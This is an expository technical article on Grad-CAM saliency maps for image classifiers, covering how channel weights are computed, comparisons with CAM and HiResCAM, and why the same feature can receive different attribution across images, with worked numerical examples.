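# Consistency of Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Across Images, and the Effect of Averaging Gradients over a Training Set

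## How Grad-CAM turns gradients into a heatmap

A saliency map, or attribution map, is an array of scores for how much each part of an input mattered to a model's output. For an image classifier, it is usually shown as a heatmap over the image, with warm colors on the regions that supported a class and cool colors elsewhere. Engineers and doctors use these maps to check whether a network relies on the object it identifies or on something that often appears beside it. One of the most widely used methods for making them is gradient-weighted class activation mapping (Grad-CAM), which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2016).

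Grad-CAM uses gradients computed for one image at a time, so the same visual feature, such as a patch of striped fur, can appear important in one photograph and unimportant in another. We need to know exactly what Grad-CAM computes to judge whether that difference comes from the network or the method, and whether averaging over many images removes it.

### Inside a convolutional classifier

A convolutional neural network passes an image, represented as a grid of pixel values, through a stack of layers. Each convolutional layer slides a set of small filters across its input. Each filter produces one output channel, a grid of numbers called a feature map. These numbers, called activations, are large where the filter's pattern occurs and small elsewhere. Filters in early layers respond to edges and colours, while those in the last layers respond to things closer to object parts. *Visualizing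 and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) introduced a way to display the input patterns that excite a given feature map.

The grid shrinks through the network. In VGG, a standard image classifier, the last convolutional layer has only 14 × 14 positions. The activations of all the channels at one position form its feature vector, which describes what the network detects there. In a layer with 512 channels, each feature vector has 512 numbers.

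Whatever lies between the chosen layer and the class scores is the head. It may be a single weighted sum or several layers with nonlinear functions between them. It outputs one number per class, the logit $y^c$, and a final function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

$$P_c = \frac{\exp(y^c)}{\sum_{c'} \exp(y^{c'})}$$

Grad-CAM normally explains the logit. A probability is a less convenient target because it also moves when the logit of some other class moves.

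### Gradients at the pixels

The derivative $\partial y^c / \partial x_i$ measures how fast the logit of class $c$ changes as pixel value $x_i$ changes and everything else stays fixed. The gradient collects these derivatives for all pixels, and one backward pass through the network computes it. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman displayed the gradient as an image in which each pixel's brightness shows the size of its derivative, $|\partial y^c / \partial x_i|$. The brightest pixels are those where a small change would move the logit most.

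A feature can contribute a lot to an output even when small changes in the feature barely affect that output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. Moving $x$ from 0 to 1 raises the output from 0 to about 0.993, close to its limit of 1, but the slope at $x = 1$ is only about 0.034. Because of this effect, usually called saturation, a gradient taken at $x = 1$ gives the feature a score close to zero even though the feature accounts for the whole output.

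Pixel gradients are also noisy. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, compare the maps to white noise and add that in practice they are not specific to a class. SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the maps over noisy copies of the image. The lack of class specificity is harder to fix. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues found that guided backpropagation, a modified pixel gradient, produced nearly the same map for both animals.

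Class activation methods avoid much of this by measuring importance at a deep layer instead of at the pixels. According to the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), feature maps have lower resolution than the image but tend to carry more information about which class is present.

### Class activation mapping

Grad-CAM's predecessor, class activation mapping (CAM), needs no explicit gradient. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, considered networks with a very simple head. It averages each feature map over all its positions (global average pooling) and then takes a weighted sum of the averages. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the activation of channel $k$ at position $(i,j)$, $Z$ for the number of positions and $w^c_k$ for the weight that connects channel $k$ to class $c$. Leaving out the bias term, the logit is

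$$y^c = \sum_k w^c_k \, \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \Big( \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij} \Big)$$

The second form reorders the summation to split the logit into one term per position. The expression in brackets is the class activation map, which shows exactly how much each position added to or subtracted from the logit.

The drawback of this method is that it requires the simple head. Many networks of the time ended in several fully connected layers (layers in which every output depends on every input), so Zhou and colleagues had to remove these, attach the simple head and retrain. In most cases this lowered classification accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points. The resulting network could locate objects without having been trained on bounding boxes. Its top-5 localization error on the ImageNet test set was 37.1%, compared with 34.2% for a version of AlexNet that had been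 trained on boxes.

### Grad-CAM step by step

Selvaraju and colleagues designed Grad-CAM to produce the same kind of map as CAM for any convolutional network, without changing the network's architecture or retraining it. Grad-CAM uses gradients to compute the weights that CAM takes from the network's final classification layer.

1. Run the image through the network and keep the activations $A^k_{ij}$ of the chosen layer.
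2. Differentiate the logit by each of these activations, which gives $\partial y^c / \partial A^k_{ij}$.
3. Average the derivatives of each channel over all positions. The result is the channel weight:

$$\alpha^c_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

4. Multiply each feature map by its channel weight, add the results, and set negative totals to zero. The function that does this last part is ReLU, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$:

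$$L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

5. Enlarge the small grid to the size of the image and rescale it to run from 0 to 1.

Up to a constant factor, a channel's weight is the rate at which the class logit would rise if the channel's activations all rose by the same small amount. A positive weight means that more of the channel's pattern counts towards the class, and a negative weight means that it counts against the class.

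Selvaraju and colleagues recommend the last convolutional layer as the best compromise between meaningful features and spatial detail, and they found that maps from shallower layers discriminate less well between classes. They apply ReLU because positions with a negative total probably belong to other categories in the picture. Without it, the maps sometimes covered more than the desired class. The rescaling in step 5 is only for display, but it scales each map to its own maximum, so the same red can stand for quite different scores in two images.

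If the network has the head that CAM requires, the derivative of the logit is $w^c_k / Z$ at every position of channel $k$ for every image, so Grad-CAM returns the CAM map up to a constant that the rescaling removes. For other heads, Grad-CAM is a new method. On ImageNet localization with VGG-16, Grad-CAM had a top-1 error of 56.51%, against 61.12% for boxes made from pixel gradients. CAM had an error of 57.20%, and its altered network was also about 3 points worse at classification, though CAM did slightly better on top-5 localization error. Draelos and Carin object to treating such scores as evidence about explanations. Their objection seems right, because a network may recognise a train by its tracks, and a correct explanation would then fall outside the box around the train.

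### A worked example, and what averaging can get wrong

Suppose a layer has two channels on a 2-by-2 grid, and the head is a single weighted sum of all eight activations, with no bias. The derivative of the head's output with respect to each activation is then that activation's weight.

| Position | Activation, channel 1 | Derivative, channel 1 | Activation, channel 2 | Derivative, channel 2 | Grad-CAM before ReLU | Gradient × activation |
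|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 3 | 0 | −2 | 4 | 12 |
| Top right | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Bottom left | 2 | −1 | 0 | −2 | 2 | −2 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 1 | 3 | −2 | −3 | −6 |

The weight of channel 1 is (3 + 1 − 1 + 1)/4 = 1, and that of channel 2 is (−2 + 2 − 2 − 2)/4 = −1. Grad-CAM therefore subtracts the second feature map from the first. At the top left this gives 1 × 4 − 1 × 0 = 4, and the other positions are computed the same way. After ReLU the map is 4, 0, 2, 0, and after rescaling it is 1, 0, 0.5, 0. The heatmap is bright at the top left and half as bright at the bottom left.

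The last column shows each position's actual contribution to the logit, and its entries add up to the logit's value of 6. Grad-CAM shows the bottom left position at half brightness although it lowered the logit by 2, and leaves the top right position dark although it raised the logit by 2.

That last column is also the map that Draelos and Carin propose under the name HiResCAM. It multiplies gradient and activation position by position and only then adds up the channels:

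$$L^{c,\,\mathrm{HiRes}}_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}$$

ReLU and rescaling follow as before. Grad-CAM multiplies each channel's feature map by a single number, so the weighted map keeps the shape of the original, with all its signs either preserved or reversed. If the head treats a pattern differently at different positions, averaging the gradients over positions loses that difference. Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM at the last convolutional layer shows exactly what each position contributed if the head is one fully connected layer. They note that neither method has this guarantee for deeper heads.

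On PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of everyday photographs, the mean distance between the Grad-CAM map and the true contributions ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, depending on class and network. The two networks tested both end in one fully connected layer. HiResCAM's distance was 0 by construction, because its map defines the true contributions in that comparison. Crowd workers compared 250 pairs of maps and for most classes judged the Grad-CAM map bigger, smoother and more focused on the object, so the less accurate map was often more convincing. The same tendency could mislead in chest scans, where Grad-CAM placed its heat for two lung findings on the heart and body wall, while HiResCAM placed it in the lungs.

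In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a VGG-like network that could not use the lower part of the image, and most of the CAM methods they examined still gave positive scores there. This can happen with Grad-CAM because each channel's weight multiplies its whole feature map, including positions where the derivative is zero.

Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree for networks whose head begins with global average pooling, because the derivative is the same at every position of a channel and averaging doesn't change it. Draelos and Carin list ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet, which are widely used, as networks of this design. The design may also explain why Grad-CAM and HiResCAM maps from MobileNetV2 looked strikingly alike in *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models* (2026). The paper attributes the similarity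 to the small 7 × 7 feature map, but standard MobileNetV2 pools globally before its classifier, which alone would be enough to explain it.

### Where the methods stand in 2026

*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers that develop or analyse maps of this kind. Most of the methods share Grad-CAM's form, a weighted sum of feature maps, and differ in how they obtain the weights. Some use higher-order derivatives. Others use no gradients and measure how the class score changes when they mask the image or delete a channel, which can take thousands of forward passes, whereas Grad-CAM needs one forward and one backward pass. The review recommends Grad-CAM-style methods as fast first-line diagnostic tools and finds no weighting rule that is faithful, sharp, fast to compute and applicable to every model.

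Papers in applied fields reach similar conclusions. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) says that Grad-CAM can be added to existing networks with little overhead, but warns that it can highlight background or imaging artefacts and that users must choose the layer carefully. Grad-CAM is known to perform poorly on small objects, which *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) attributes to the spatial averaging. *On Thin Ice* (2025), which explains an animal detector for aerial images, avoided Grad-CAM for this reason and used HiResCAM and a related method. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) calls Grad-CAM a proxy for the network's decision mechanism rather than a direct readout of it.

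### Local and global explanations

An explanation is local if it concerns one input, and global if it describes the model's behaviour over a whole dataset. Draelos and Carin illustrate this with the regression $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The coefficients $w_1$ and $w_2$ are a global explanation because they hold for every input, while the products $w_1x_1$ and $w_2x_2$ are a local explanation because they give each feature's contribution to a particular $y$. Sarpong and Commey class the whole CAM family as local, and include SAGE for contrast, a global method that scores a feature by how much of the model's predictive performance over a dataset depends on it.

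Grad-CAM uses feature maps and channel weights that are both specific to each image. The feature maps have to be, or the heatmap could not show where anything is. Grad-CAM also recalculates the weights for each image, using derivatives at that image's activations, so they are not global even though they resemble regression coefficients. Selvaraju and colleagues describe a channel weight as a partial linearization of the part of the network after the chosen layer, meaning a straight-line approximation to a function that generally curves. Such an approximation is good near the point where it is made, and that point differs from image to image.

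## What it means for saliency maps to be consistent across inputs

Grad-CAM can score the same feature vector at 4 in one photograph and at 1 in another. A saliency method that never does this has cross-sample consistency: equal feature vectors receive equal attribution in different images. The definition presupposes a fixed network, layer and class. Write $v_{n,p}$ for the feature vector at position $p$ of image $n$, and $a_{n,p}$ for its attribution. The method is consistent if there is a single function $g$ such that

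$$a_{n,p} = g(v_{n,p}) \quad \text{for every image } n \text{ and position } p$$

The function can have any shape, as long as the attribution depends only on the feature vector and not on the rest of the image or the vector's position in the grid.

Grad-CAM meets this condition if its channel weights are the same for all images. Setting negative totals to zero preserves consistency, because the result at each position depends only on the total there. The final rescaling breaks consistency, even for CAM, whose weights never change, so a test of consistency has to use the raw scores. The test also has to compare feature vectors from different images, because Grad-CAM applies the same weights at every position within one image and so is always consistent there.

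The problem is easy to see in satellite images. Stomberg, Leonhardt and colleagues (2023), in *Recognizing protected and anthropogenic patterns in landscapes using interpretable machine learning*, trained a network to tell protected land in Norway, Sweden and Finland from farmland and built-up areas. They cut a larger scene into four tiles and ran Grad-CAM on each, and the intensity of the maps varied from tile to tile. According to them, patterns within an image influence each other, so similar patterns can receive different attributions in different images. This makes it harder to compare a forest in one tile with a forest in another.

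### A measure of consistency

Few methods will satisfy the definition exactly, so it helps to have a measure of how close they come. One option is to sort the attributions into groups with equal feature vectors and ask how much of the variance lies between the groups. With $\bar a$ for the mean of all attributions and $\bar a_G$ for the mean of group $G$, the share of the variance that the feature vector explains is

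$$R = 1 - \frac{\sum_G \sum_{i \in G} (a_i - \bar a_G)^2}{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}$$

The numerator is the variation within groups and the denominator is the total variation. If equal feature vectors always receive equal attribution, the numerator is zero and $R$ is 1. If knowing the feature vector doesn't help predict the attribution, $R$ is 0.

Take six made-up attributions for two feature vectors, each of which occurs in three images:

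| Feature vector | First image | Second image | Third image | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped fur | 5 | 6 | 7 | 6 |
| Grass | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The overall mean is 4, and the squared deviations from it are 1, 4, 9, 9, 4 and 1, which add up to 28. The squared deviations from the group means are 1, 0 and 1 for both fur and grass, which add up to 4. So $R = 1 - 4/28 \approx 0.86$. If we swap the 7 and the 1, fur has 5, 6 and 1 and grass has 7, 2 and 3. Both group means are then 4, so the squared deviations from them add up to 28 and $R$ is 0, even though the six numbers are the same.

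Real feature vectors are almost never equal, so the groups have to contain similar ones. The layer that Stomberg and colleagues explain has only three channels, with values between −1 and 1. They divide this space into cubes with sides of 0.1, which gives 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 cubes, and each cube could serve as a group. If the cubes are so small that each holds one vector, there is no variation within groups and $R$ is 1 regardless of the method, but cubes that are too large mix features that the network treats differently.

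Chance also raises $R$ when groups are small. Shuffling $N$ attributions at random among $K$ groups gives an average $R$ of $(K-1)/(N-1)$, which is 0.2 for the six values above. This hardly matters with 8,000 cubes and the more than one billion training pixels that Stomberg and colleagues used, but it has a large effect in a layer with 512 channels. Cutting each channel's range in half would already give $2^{512}$ cells, nearly all of them empty, so one would have to cluster the vectors instead, and $R$ would depend on the clustering method. Values of $R$ are therefore comparable only between saliency methods scored on the same images with the same groups.

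### Other properties called consistency

Researchers also use "consistency" and "robustness" for several other properties, and a method can have one without the others. These properties differ in what changes between the two maps being compared.

| Property | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-sample consistency | The image around a feature | Feature vector, network, saliency method |
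| Stability | The image, slightly | Network, saliency method |
| Agreement under transformations | The image, by a flip, shift or crop | Network, saliency method |
| Agreement between methods | The saliency method | Image, network |
| Agreement between networks | The trained weights or the architecture | Image, saliency method |

Stability concerns an image and a near copy of it. In *Robustness of Visual Explanations to Common Data Augmentation Methods*, Tětková and Hansen (2023) examine how explanations respond to everyday alterations and expect them to stay the same when, for example, only the colours change. A stable method can still be inconsistent, because two photographs that share a patch of fur may otherwise be very different. A consistent method can also be unstable. For example, if $g$ jumps from 0 to 1 when an activation passes some threshold, a tiny change to the image can alter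 the map completely.

The word "robustness" can also refer to the prediction instead of the map. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues, 2020) measures the smallest change to the features marked as relevant that changes the predicted class. A small minimum change is a good sign because it means the marked features matter to the prediction, but it doesn't show whether the map would stay consistent under the same change.

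Daroya, Sun and Maji (2023), in *COSE*, measured stability and agreement under transformations together. They altered images by blurring them or changing their contrast, brightness or colour, and also by shifting, rotating or flipping them. When the predicted class stayed the same, the map was supposed to stay the same too, or to move with the image. Their consistency score is the average similarity between the two maps in these cases, after undoing any shift or flip. The similarity index they use is 1 for identical maps. Their sensitivity score covers the cases in which the prediction changed, either because of the alteration or because they replaced the network with an earlier version of itself from partway through training. Here the maps should differ, so the score is the average of 1 minus the similarity. COSE is the harmonic mean of the two:

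$$\text{COSE} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{sensitivity} \cdot \text{consistency}}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{consistency}}$$

Daroya and colleagues scored seven saliency methods on eight networks and five datasets. Grad-CAM came first overall with 64.66%, ahead of BlurIG, a method that adds up gradients while gradually blurring the image, with 63.23%. Grad-CAM also scored highest in 65% of the combinations of network and dataset. It did poorly on a dataset of 200 bird species, scoring only 44.01% on a ResNet50 network. They suspect that its large highlighted areas hide the small differences between species.

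COSE assumes that blurring an image should not change its saliency map, which is open to doubt. A blur can remove the texture that a network relied on but leave the shape, and the network may still name the right class from the shape alone. A faithful map should change in that case, but COSE would lower its score for changing.

Pillai, Abbasi Koohpayegani and colleagues (2021), in *Consistent Explanations by Contrastive Learning*, left Grad-CAM as it was and changed the network instead. Their method, Contrastive Grad-CAM Consistency (CGC), adds a term to the training loss. Let $h(x)$ be the Grad-CAM map of image $x$ and $T_i$ a random combination of scaling, cropping and flipping. For image $x_i$ in a batch, the term is

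$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(T_i(h(x_i)),\, h(T_i(x_i)))/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(T_i(h(x_i)),\, h(T_j(x_j)))/\tau\big)}$$

where sim is the cosine similarity of two maps and $\tau$ is a constant, set to 0.5. The numerator grows when transforming the map gives the same result as mapping the transformed image. The denominator also contains the maps of the other images in the batch, so the loss falls when an image's map differs from theirs.

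Pillai and colleagues trained a ResNet50 on ImageNet with and without this term. With it, the share of the Grad-CAM heat inside the box around the object rose from 54.77% to 71.75%, while classification accuracy fell from 76.13% to 74.60%. They also scored the networks with a second saliency method, contrastive top-down attention. By that method, the share inside the box rose only from 74.78% to 75.50%. They interpret this as evidence that the improvement generalizes, but much of it may be specific to Grad-CAM. If the network had learned to rely much more on the object, we would expect a larger gain from the second method too, even though it started from a higher level.

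Neither COSE nor CGC tests cross-sample consistency. A flipped photograph of a car still shows the wheel next to the same doors and windows, so Grad-CAM will probably give the wheel about the same weight as before. Grad-CAM could pass every test of this kind and still weight the wheel differently in a photograph of a different object.

### Agreement between methods and between networks

Stomberg (2026), in *Improving Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks with Applications to Land Cover Mapping*, uses "inconsistencies" to mean disagreements between saliency methods, for instance between Grad-CAM and methods that mask parts of the image and measure the change in output. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, measured such a disagreement between two masking methods. They froze the convolutional layers of six pretrained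 networks and trained ten small heads for each to predict how authentic people had rated 1,367 AI-generated images. They then averaged the predictions of all 60 models and explained the average for a few images in two ways. One method masked patches of the image directly, and the other, LIME, fitted a simple linear model to the effects of masking larger regions. The LIME models reproduced the predictions moderately well, with an $R^2$ of about 0.6 to 0.7, but the two sets of maps had a correlation of only about 0.5 to 0.6.

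Agreement between methods and cross-sample consistency are independent in principle. Two methods can agree on every image while both rate the same fur differently from image to image. They can also disagree while each is consistent, if each follows a different fixed function of the feature vector. In practice, the two properties may be connected. Stomberg, Reißner and colleagues found in *Building consistency in explanations* that replacing attributions with averages over similar feature vectors raised the correlation between methods by 0.18 on average. A plausible reason is that each method has its own image-specific errors, which averaging reduces.

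Agreement between networks is a different matter again. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand, in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, trained 30 copies of each of several networks that differed only in their random starting weights and the random order of the training data. For every image they computed the mean map $\mu$ over the 30 copies and the standard deviation $\sigma$ at each pixel, and then the signal-to-noise ratio $\lVert\mu\rVert / \lVert\sigma\rVert$. At a ratio of 1, the copies differ from their mean by as much as the mean map contains. These are the averages for three architectures and two image datasets:

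| Saliency method | Lowest ratio | Highest ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel gradient | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Grad-CAM, top layer | 0.82 | 3.17 |
| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 0.61 | 1.25 |
| SHAP | 0.25 | 0.42 |

The copies were about equally good classifiers. For example, the 30 ResNet18 networks trained on a ten-class subset of ImageNet all had accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%. Their pixel gradients still differed so much that the noise was about 70% larger than the signal. Top-layer Grad-CAM was the most consistent method, though Woerl and colleagues found pairs of networks whose Grad-CAM maps would suggest different interpretations. Starting every copy from the same weights raised the signal-to-noise ratio for pixel gradients only from 0.69 to 0.83, so the order of the training data matters too.

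They also trained small networks on pictures of clothing to find out where the noise comes from. Wider layers raised the signal-to-noise ratio, while adding layers lowered it and adding nonlinear functions lowered it most. Averaging the maps of 30 networks should raise the ratio by a factor of about 5.5, because averaging divides independent noise by the square root of the number of networks. This method averages over many networks for one image, whereas harmonization and training-set averaging use one network and many images.

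Whether such disagreement is a fault depends on what the maps are for. Woerl and colleagues have in mind a researcher who trains a classifier on tissue samples to learn which tissue features predict an outcome. That researcher wants to know about tumours, so anything in the map that comes from the random start is noise. But someone auditing a particular network before a hospital uses it wants to know about that network, including any effects of its random start. Two networks may have learned to use different features, in which case correct maps of them should differ. Woerl and colleagues accept this point when they suggest that SHAP may have the lowest ratios because it is highly specific to the features each model uses.

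The ten heads in the authenticity study agreed much better. For a given pretrained network, their Grad-CAM maps had average correlations between 0.78 and 0.99. This test was much easier than that of Woerl and colleagues, because the convolutional layers were frozen, so all ten heads received identical feature maps. Correlation also overstates the agreement between smooth maps. For the two networks with the lowest correlations, the most strongly marked 5% of pixels had an overlap (intersection divided by union) of only 0.41 and 0.46.

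Agreement between architectures was generally weak, and for the masking method it was near zero on average. This was partly because the networks had learned different things. Two VGG networks predicted authenticity ratings about as well as some of the others, but their predictions had almost no relation to authenticity once Re Depaolini and Hasson controlled for image quality.

Cross-sample consistency has no direct counterpart for separately trained networks, because they share no feature vectors. For example, channel 7 may respond to fur in one network and to wheels in another.

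### Consistent maps that say nothing

A method can be perfectly consistent without revealing anything about the network. For example, if a method gives every position of every image the score 0.5, equal feature vectors always receive equal attribution. The measure $R$ is undefined in this case because the total variation is zero, but other methods have an $R$ of 1 and still show the same map for every class. One such method scores each position by the length of its feature vector. Another picks random channel weights once and uses them for every image and class.

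Training for consistency can push a network towards maps that are consistent but useless. Pillai and colleagues repeated their experiment without comparing an image's map with those of other images, so the added term rewarded only agreement between a map and its transformed version. The heat spread over the whole image. For ResNet50, the share inside the object's box was 39.84%, compared with 54.77% after ordinary training. Accuracy was 74.80%, slightly higher than with the full method, so nobody could have told from accuracy alone that the maps had become useless.

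COSE would also give the constant map a score of 0. The map's consistency would be 1, but its sensitivity would be 0 because it never changes when the prediction does, and COSE is the harmonic mean of the two. COSE might not give a low score to the map of vector lengths, which changes whenever the activations do.

A consistent map can also be specific and wrong. In the worked example with two channels, the derivatives are the same for every image, so Grad-CAM is perfectly consistent. But an activation of 2 in the first channel adds 6 to the logit at the top left and subtracts 2 from it at the bottom left, while Grad-CAM scores the activation at 2 in both places. HiResCAM scores both contributions correctly, which requires giving equal feature vectors different scores at different locations.

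### The argument from fixed parameters

If consistency guarantees so little, why want it? Apart from the convenience of comparing maps, there is an argument that inconsistent maps must be mistaken:

1. An explanation should describe the model.
2. The model has the same parameters for every image.
3. It therefore applies the same rule to every image.
4. So equal feature vectors should receive equal attribution.

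The first premise is acceptable if it allows for local explanations. If a network relied on the rails in one photograph of a train, that is a fact about the network, even if it relies on something else in the next photograph. The second premise is true of an ordinary trained classifier, and the third follows from it.

The fourth step does not follow. The head applies one rule to all the feature vectors of an image together, and a fixed rule for the whole set does not imply a fixed contribution from each member. Suppose a head has learned that wheels are evidence for "car" only if there is a car body as well. Let $w$ be the activation for a wheel and $b$ the activation for a body, and let the logit be $\mathrm{ReLU}(w + b - 3)$. Compare a street scene with a kitchen in which a serving trolley has the same kind of wheel:

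| Picture | $w$ | $b$ | Logit | Logit without the wheel | Effect of the wheel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The parameters and the wheel's activation are the same in both rows. Removing the wheel lowers the logit by 1 in the street picture and leaves it unchanged in the kitchen picture. A consistent map has to give both wheels the same score $s$. It is then off by $|s - 1|$ in one picture and by $|s|$ in the other, and these errors add up to at least 1 for any $s$. A score of 0.5 equals the wheel's average effect over the two pictures, but it is off by 0.5 in each.

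The step from 3 to 4 holds for a head that scores each position separately by the same rule and adds up the scores, as CAM's head does. It fails for heads that combine positions nonlinearly, as in the wheel example, and for heads that weight positions differently, as in the example with two channels. Most networks with several layers after the chosen one, including the VGG networks on which Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM, have heads that combine positions nonlinearly.

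Consistency demands less of a saliency map when the chosen layer is later in the network. The wheel example assumes that the two wheels have the same feature vector. In a deep layer, each position responds to a large part of the image, so the vector for the street wheel may already contain some information about the car body beside it. A consistent map could then rate the two wheels differently. Cross-sample consistency therefore rules out only the context dependence that arises in the head, after the chosen layer.

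This also limits what we can learn from $R$. If a method has an $R$ of 0.6, the other 40% of the variance may be error, or it may correctly reflect that wheels mattered in some pictures and not in others. We cannot tell which from the attributions alone. We would have to remove the wheel from each picture and check whether the drop in the logit varies in the same way as the scores.

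## Why the same feature gets different weight in different images

Grad-CAM can give equal feature vectors different raw scores only if its channel weights differ between images. In many common networks they never do.

### When the weights are the same for every image

Suppose a network has the head that CAM requires. With $F_k$ for the average of feature map $k$ and $\beta^c$ for the bias, the logit is computed as follows:

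$$F_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}, \qquad y^c = \beta^c + \sum_k w^c_k F_k$$

Raising a single activation by a small amount raises $F_k$ by $1/Z$ of that amount and leaves the other averages alone. The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial F_k}\cdot\frac{\partial F_k}{\partial A^k_{ij}} = \frac{w^c_k}{Z}$$

The right-hand side contains no activations, so the derivative is the same at every position of every image. The channel weight is the average of $Z$ of these equal derivatives, so it is also $w^c_k/Z$, and the map before ReLU is the CAM map divided by $Z$. Selvaraju and colleagues prove the equivalence in essentially this way.

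The derivation assumes that the chosen layer comes directly before the pooling, that everything after the pooling is linear, and that the map is computed for a logit. The weights can be constant without the pooling, as the earlier example with two channels showed. A function has the same gradient at every input only if it is a linear function plus a constant.

At the last convolutional layer of a standard ResNet, Grad-CAM uses the same weights for "zebra" in every photograph. If the same striped fur looks hot in one heatmap and cool in another, the cause must be the rescaling of each heatmap or a difference between the feature vectors.

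*Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (Karjauv, 2026) applies the final layer of such a head to the feature vector at each position instead of to the average. This gives a grid of local logits, each equal to the CAM score plus the bias. Because the layer is linear, their mean is the image's logit. The grid covers all classes, so it shows which class the head would choose at each position. In five pretrained ImageNet classifiers, the correct class ranked first at one or more positions on the object in over 90% of images. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong, a ResNet-50 classified only 7.2% of images correctly but ranked the correct class first somewhere on its grid in 38.9%. This count is lenient because one position is enough, but it suggests that other positions often outweighed correct local evidence in the average.

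Because the rule is the same everywhere, the local logits are perfectly consistent. Context can still affect them through the feature vectors. Karjauv covered the objects and counted how often at least one background position still got the object's class:

| Network | Object visible | Object covered |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 34.5% | 28.7% |
| MaxViT | 90.3% | 37.9% |

MaxViT uses self-attention, which mixes information from distant parts of the image, and the feature vectors at its background positions evidently contained information about the object. Two patches of grass that look alike to a person can therefore have quite different feature vectors in such a network, so they can get different scores without violating cross-sample consistency.

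One can also build constant gradients into a network from the start. Farvardin and Chapman (2026), in *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, reserve $R$ channels of the last layer for each class and define the class score as the average of those channels over all $Z$ positions. The derivative is then $1/(RZ)$ for a class's own channels and zero for all others. (Their proof has $1/R$, which makes no difference after rescaling.) The Grad-CAM map is the average of the class's feature maps, so one forward pass gives the maps for every class. The maps did well in their tests of attribution quality, though not as well as methods that mask the image thousands of times.

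The derivatives are constant only for the scores before the network's last step, which divides each class score by the sum of all scores. The derivatives of the divided scores depend on the image.

### ReLU layers in the head

Many heads contain hidden layers. Take a head with one hidden layer of ReLU units between the pooled activations and the logit:

$$y = d + \sum_m u_m \,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(c_m + \sum_k v_{mk} F_k\Big)$$

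A unit is on if its bracket is positive and off otherwise. Only the units that are on contribute to the derivative:

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial F_k} = \sum_{m \text{ on}} u_m v_{mk}$$

The parameters $u_m$ and $v_{mk}$ are fixed, but the set of active units depends on the whole image. The head is linear, with constant derivatives, until a unit switches on or off, which moves the head to another linear piece with different derivatives. VGG-16's head has two hidden layers of 4,096 units each and therefore an enormous number of pieces, so two photographs will hardly ever fall on the same one. The max-pooling step after the last convolutional layer has the same effect, because it keeps only the largest of several neighbouring activations, and which one is largest depends on the image.

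The smallest useful example has two pooled features and one unit:

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}(F_1 + F_2 - 1)$$

Compare two images in which $F_1$ is equal and $F_2$ is not:

| Image | $F_1$ | $F_2$ | Output $y$ | Gradient for $F_1$ | Drop in $y$ if $F_1$ is set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In image A the sum inside the brackets is 0.7, so the unit is on and the output rises one for one with $F_1$. In image B the sum is −0.1, so the unit is off and small changes in $F_1$ have no effect on the output. Grad-CAM therefore gives the feature a weight proportional to 1 in image A and a weight of 0 in image B.

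The inconsistency accurately reflects how the network behaves, as it did for the wheels in the street and the kitchen. The last column shows that the feature's effect depends on context, and averaging the two gradients to 0.5 would hide this.

The gradient is less accurate about the size of the effect. In image A, gradient times activation gives 0.8, but the actual drop is 0.7, because the unit switches off once $F_1$ has fallen to 0.1 and reducing $F_1$ further has no effect. This error becomes large near the switching point. If $F_1$ stays at 0.8 and $F_2$ is 0.21 in one image and 0.19 in another, the gradient is 1 in the first image and 0 in the second, but removing $F_1$ lowers the output by only 0.01 in the first and 0 in the second. Nearly all of the inconsistency between these two images is an artefact of measuring importance by the slope at one point.

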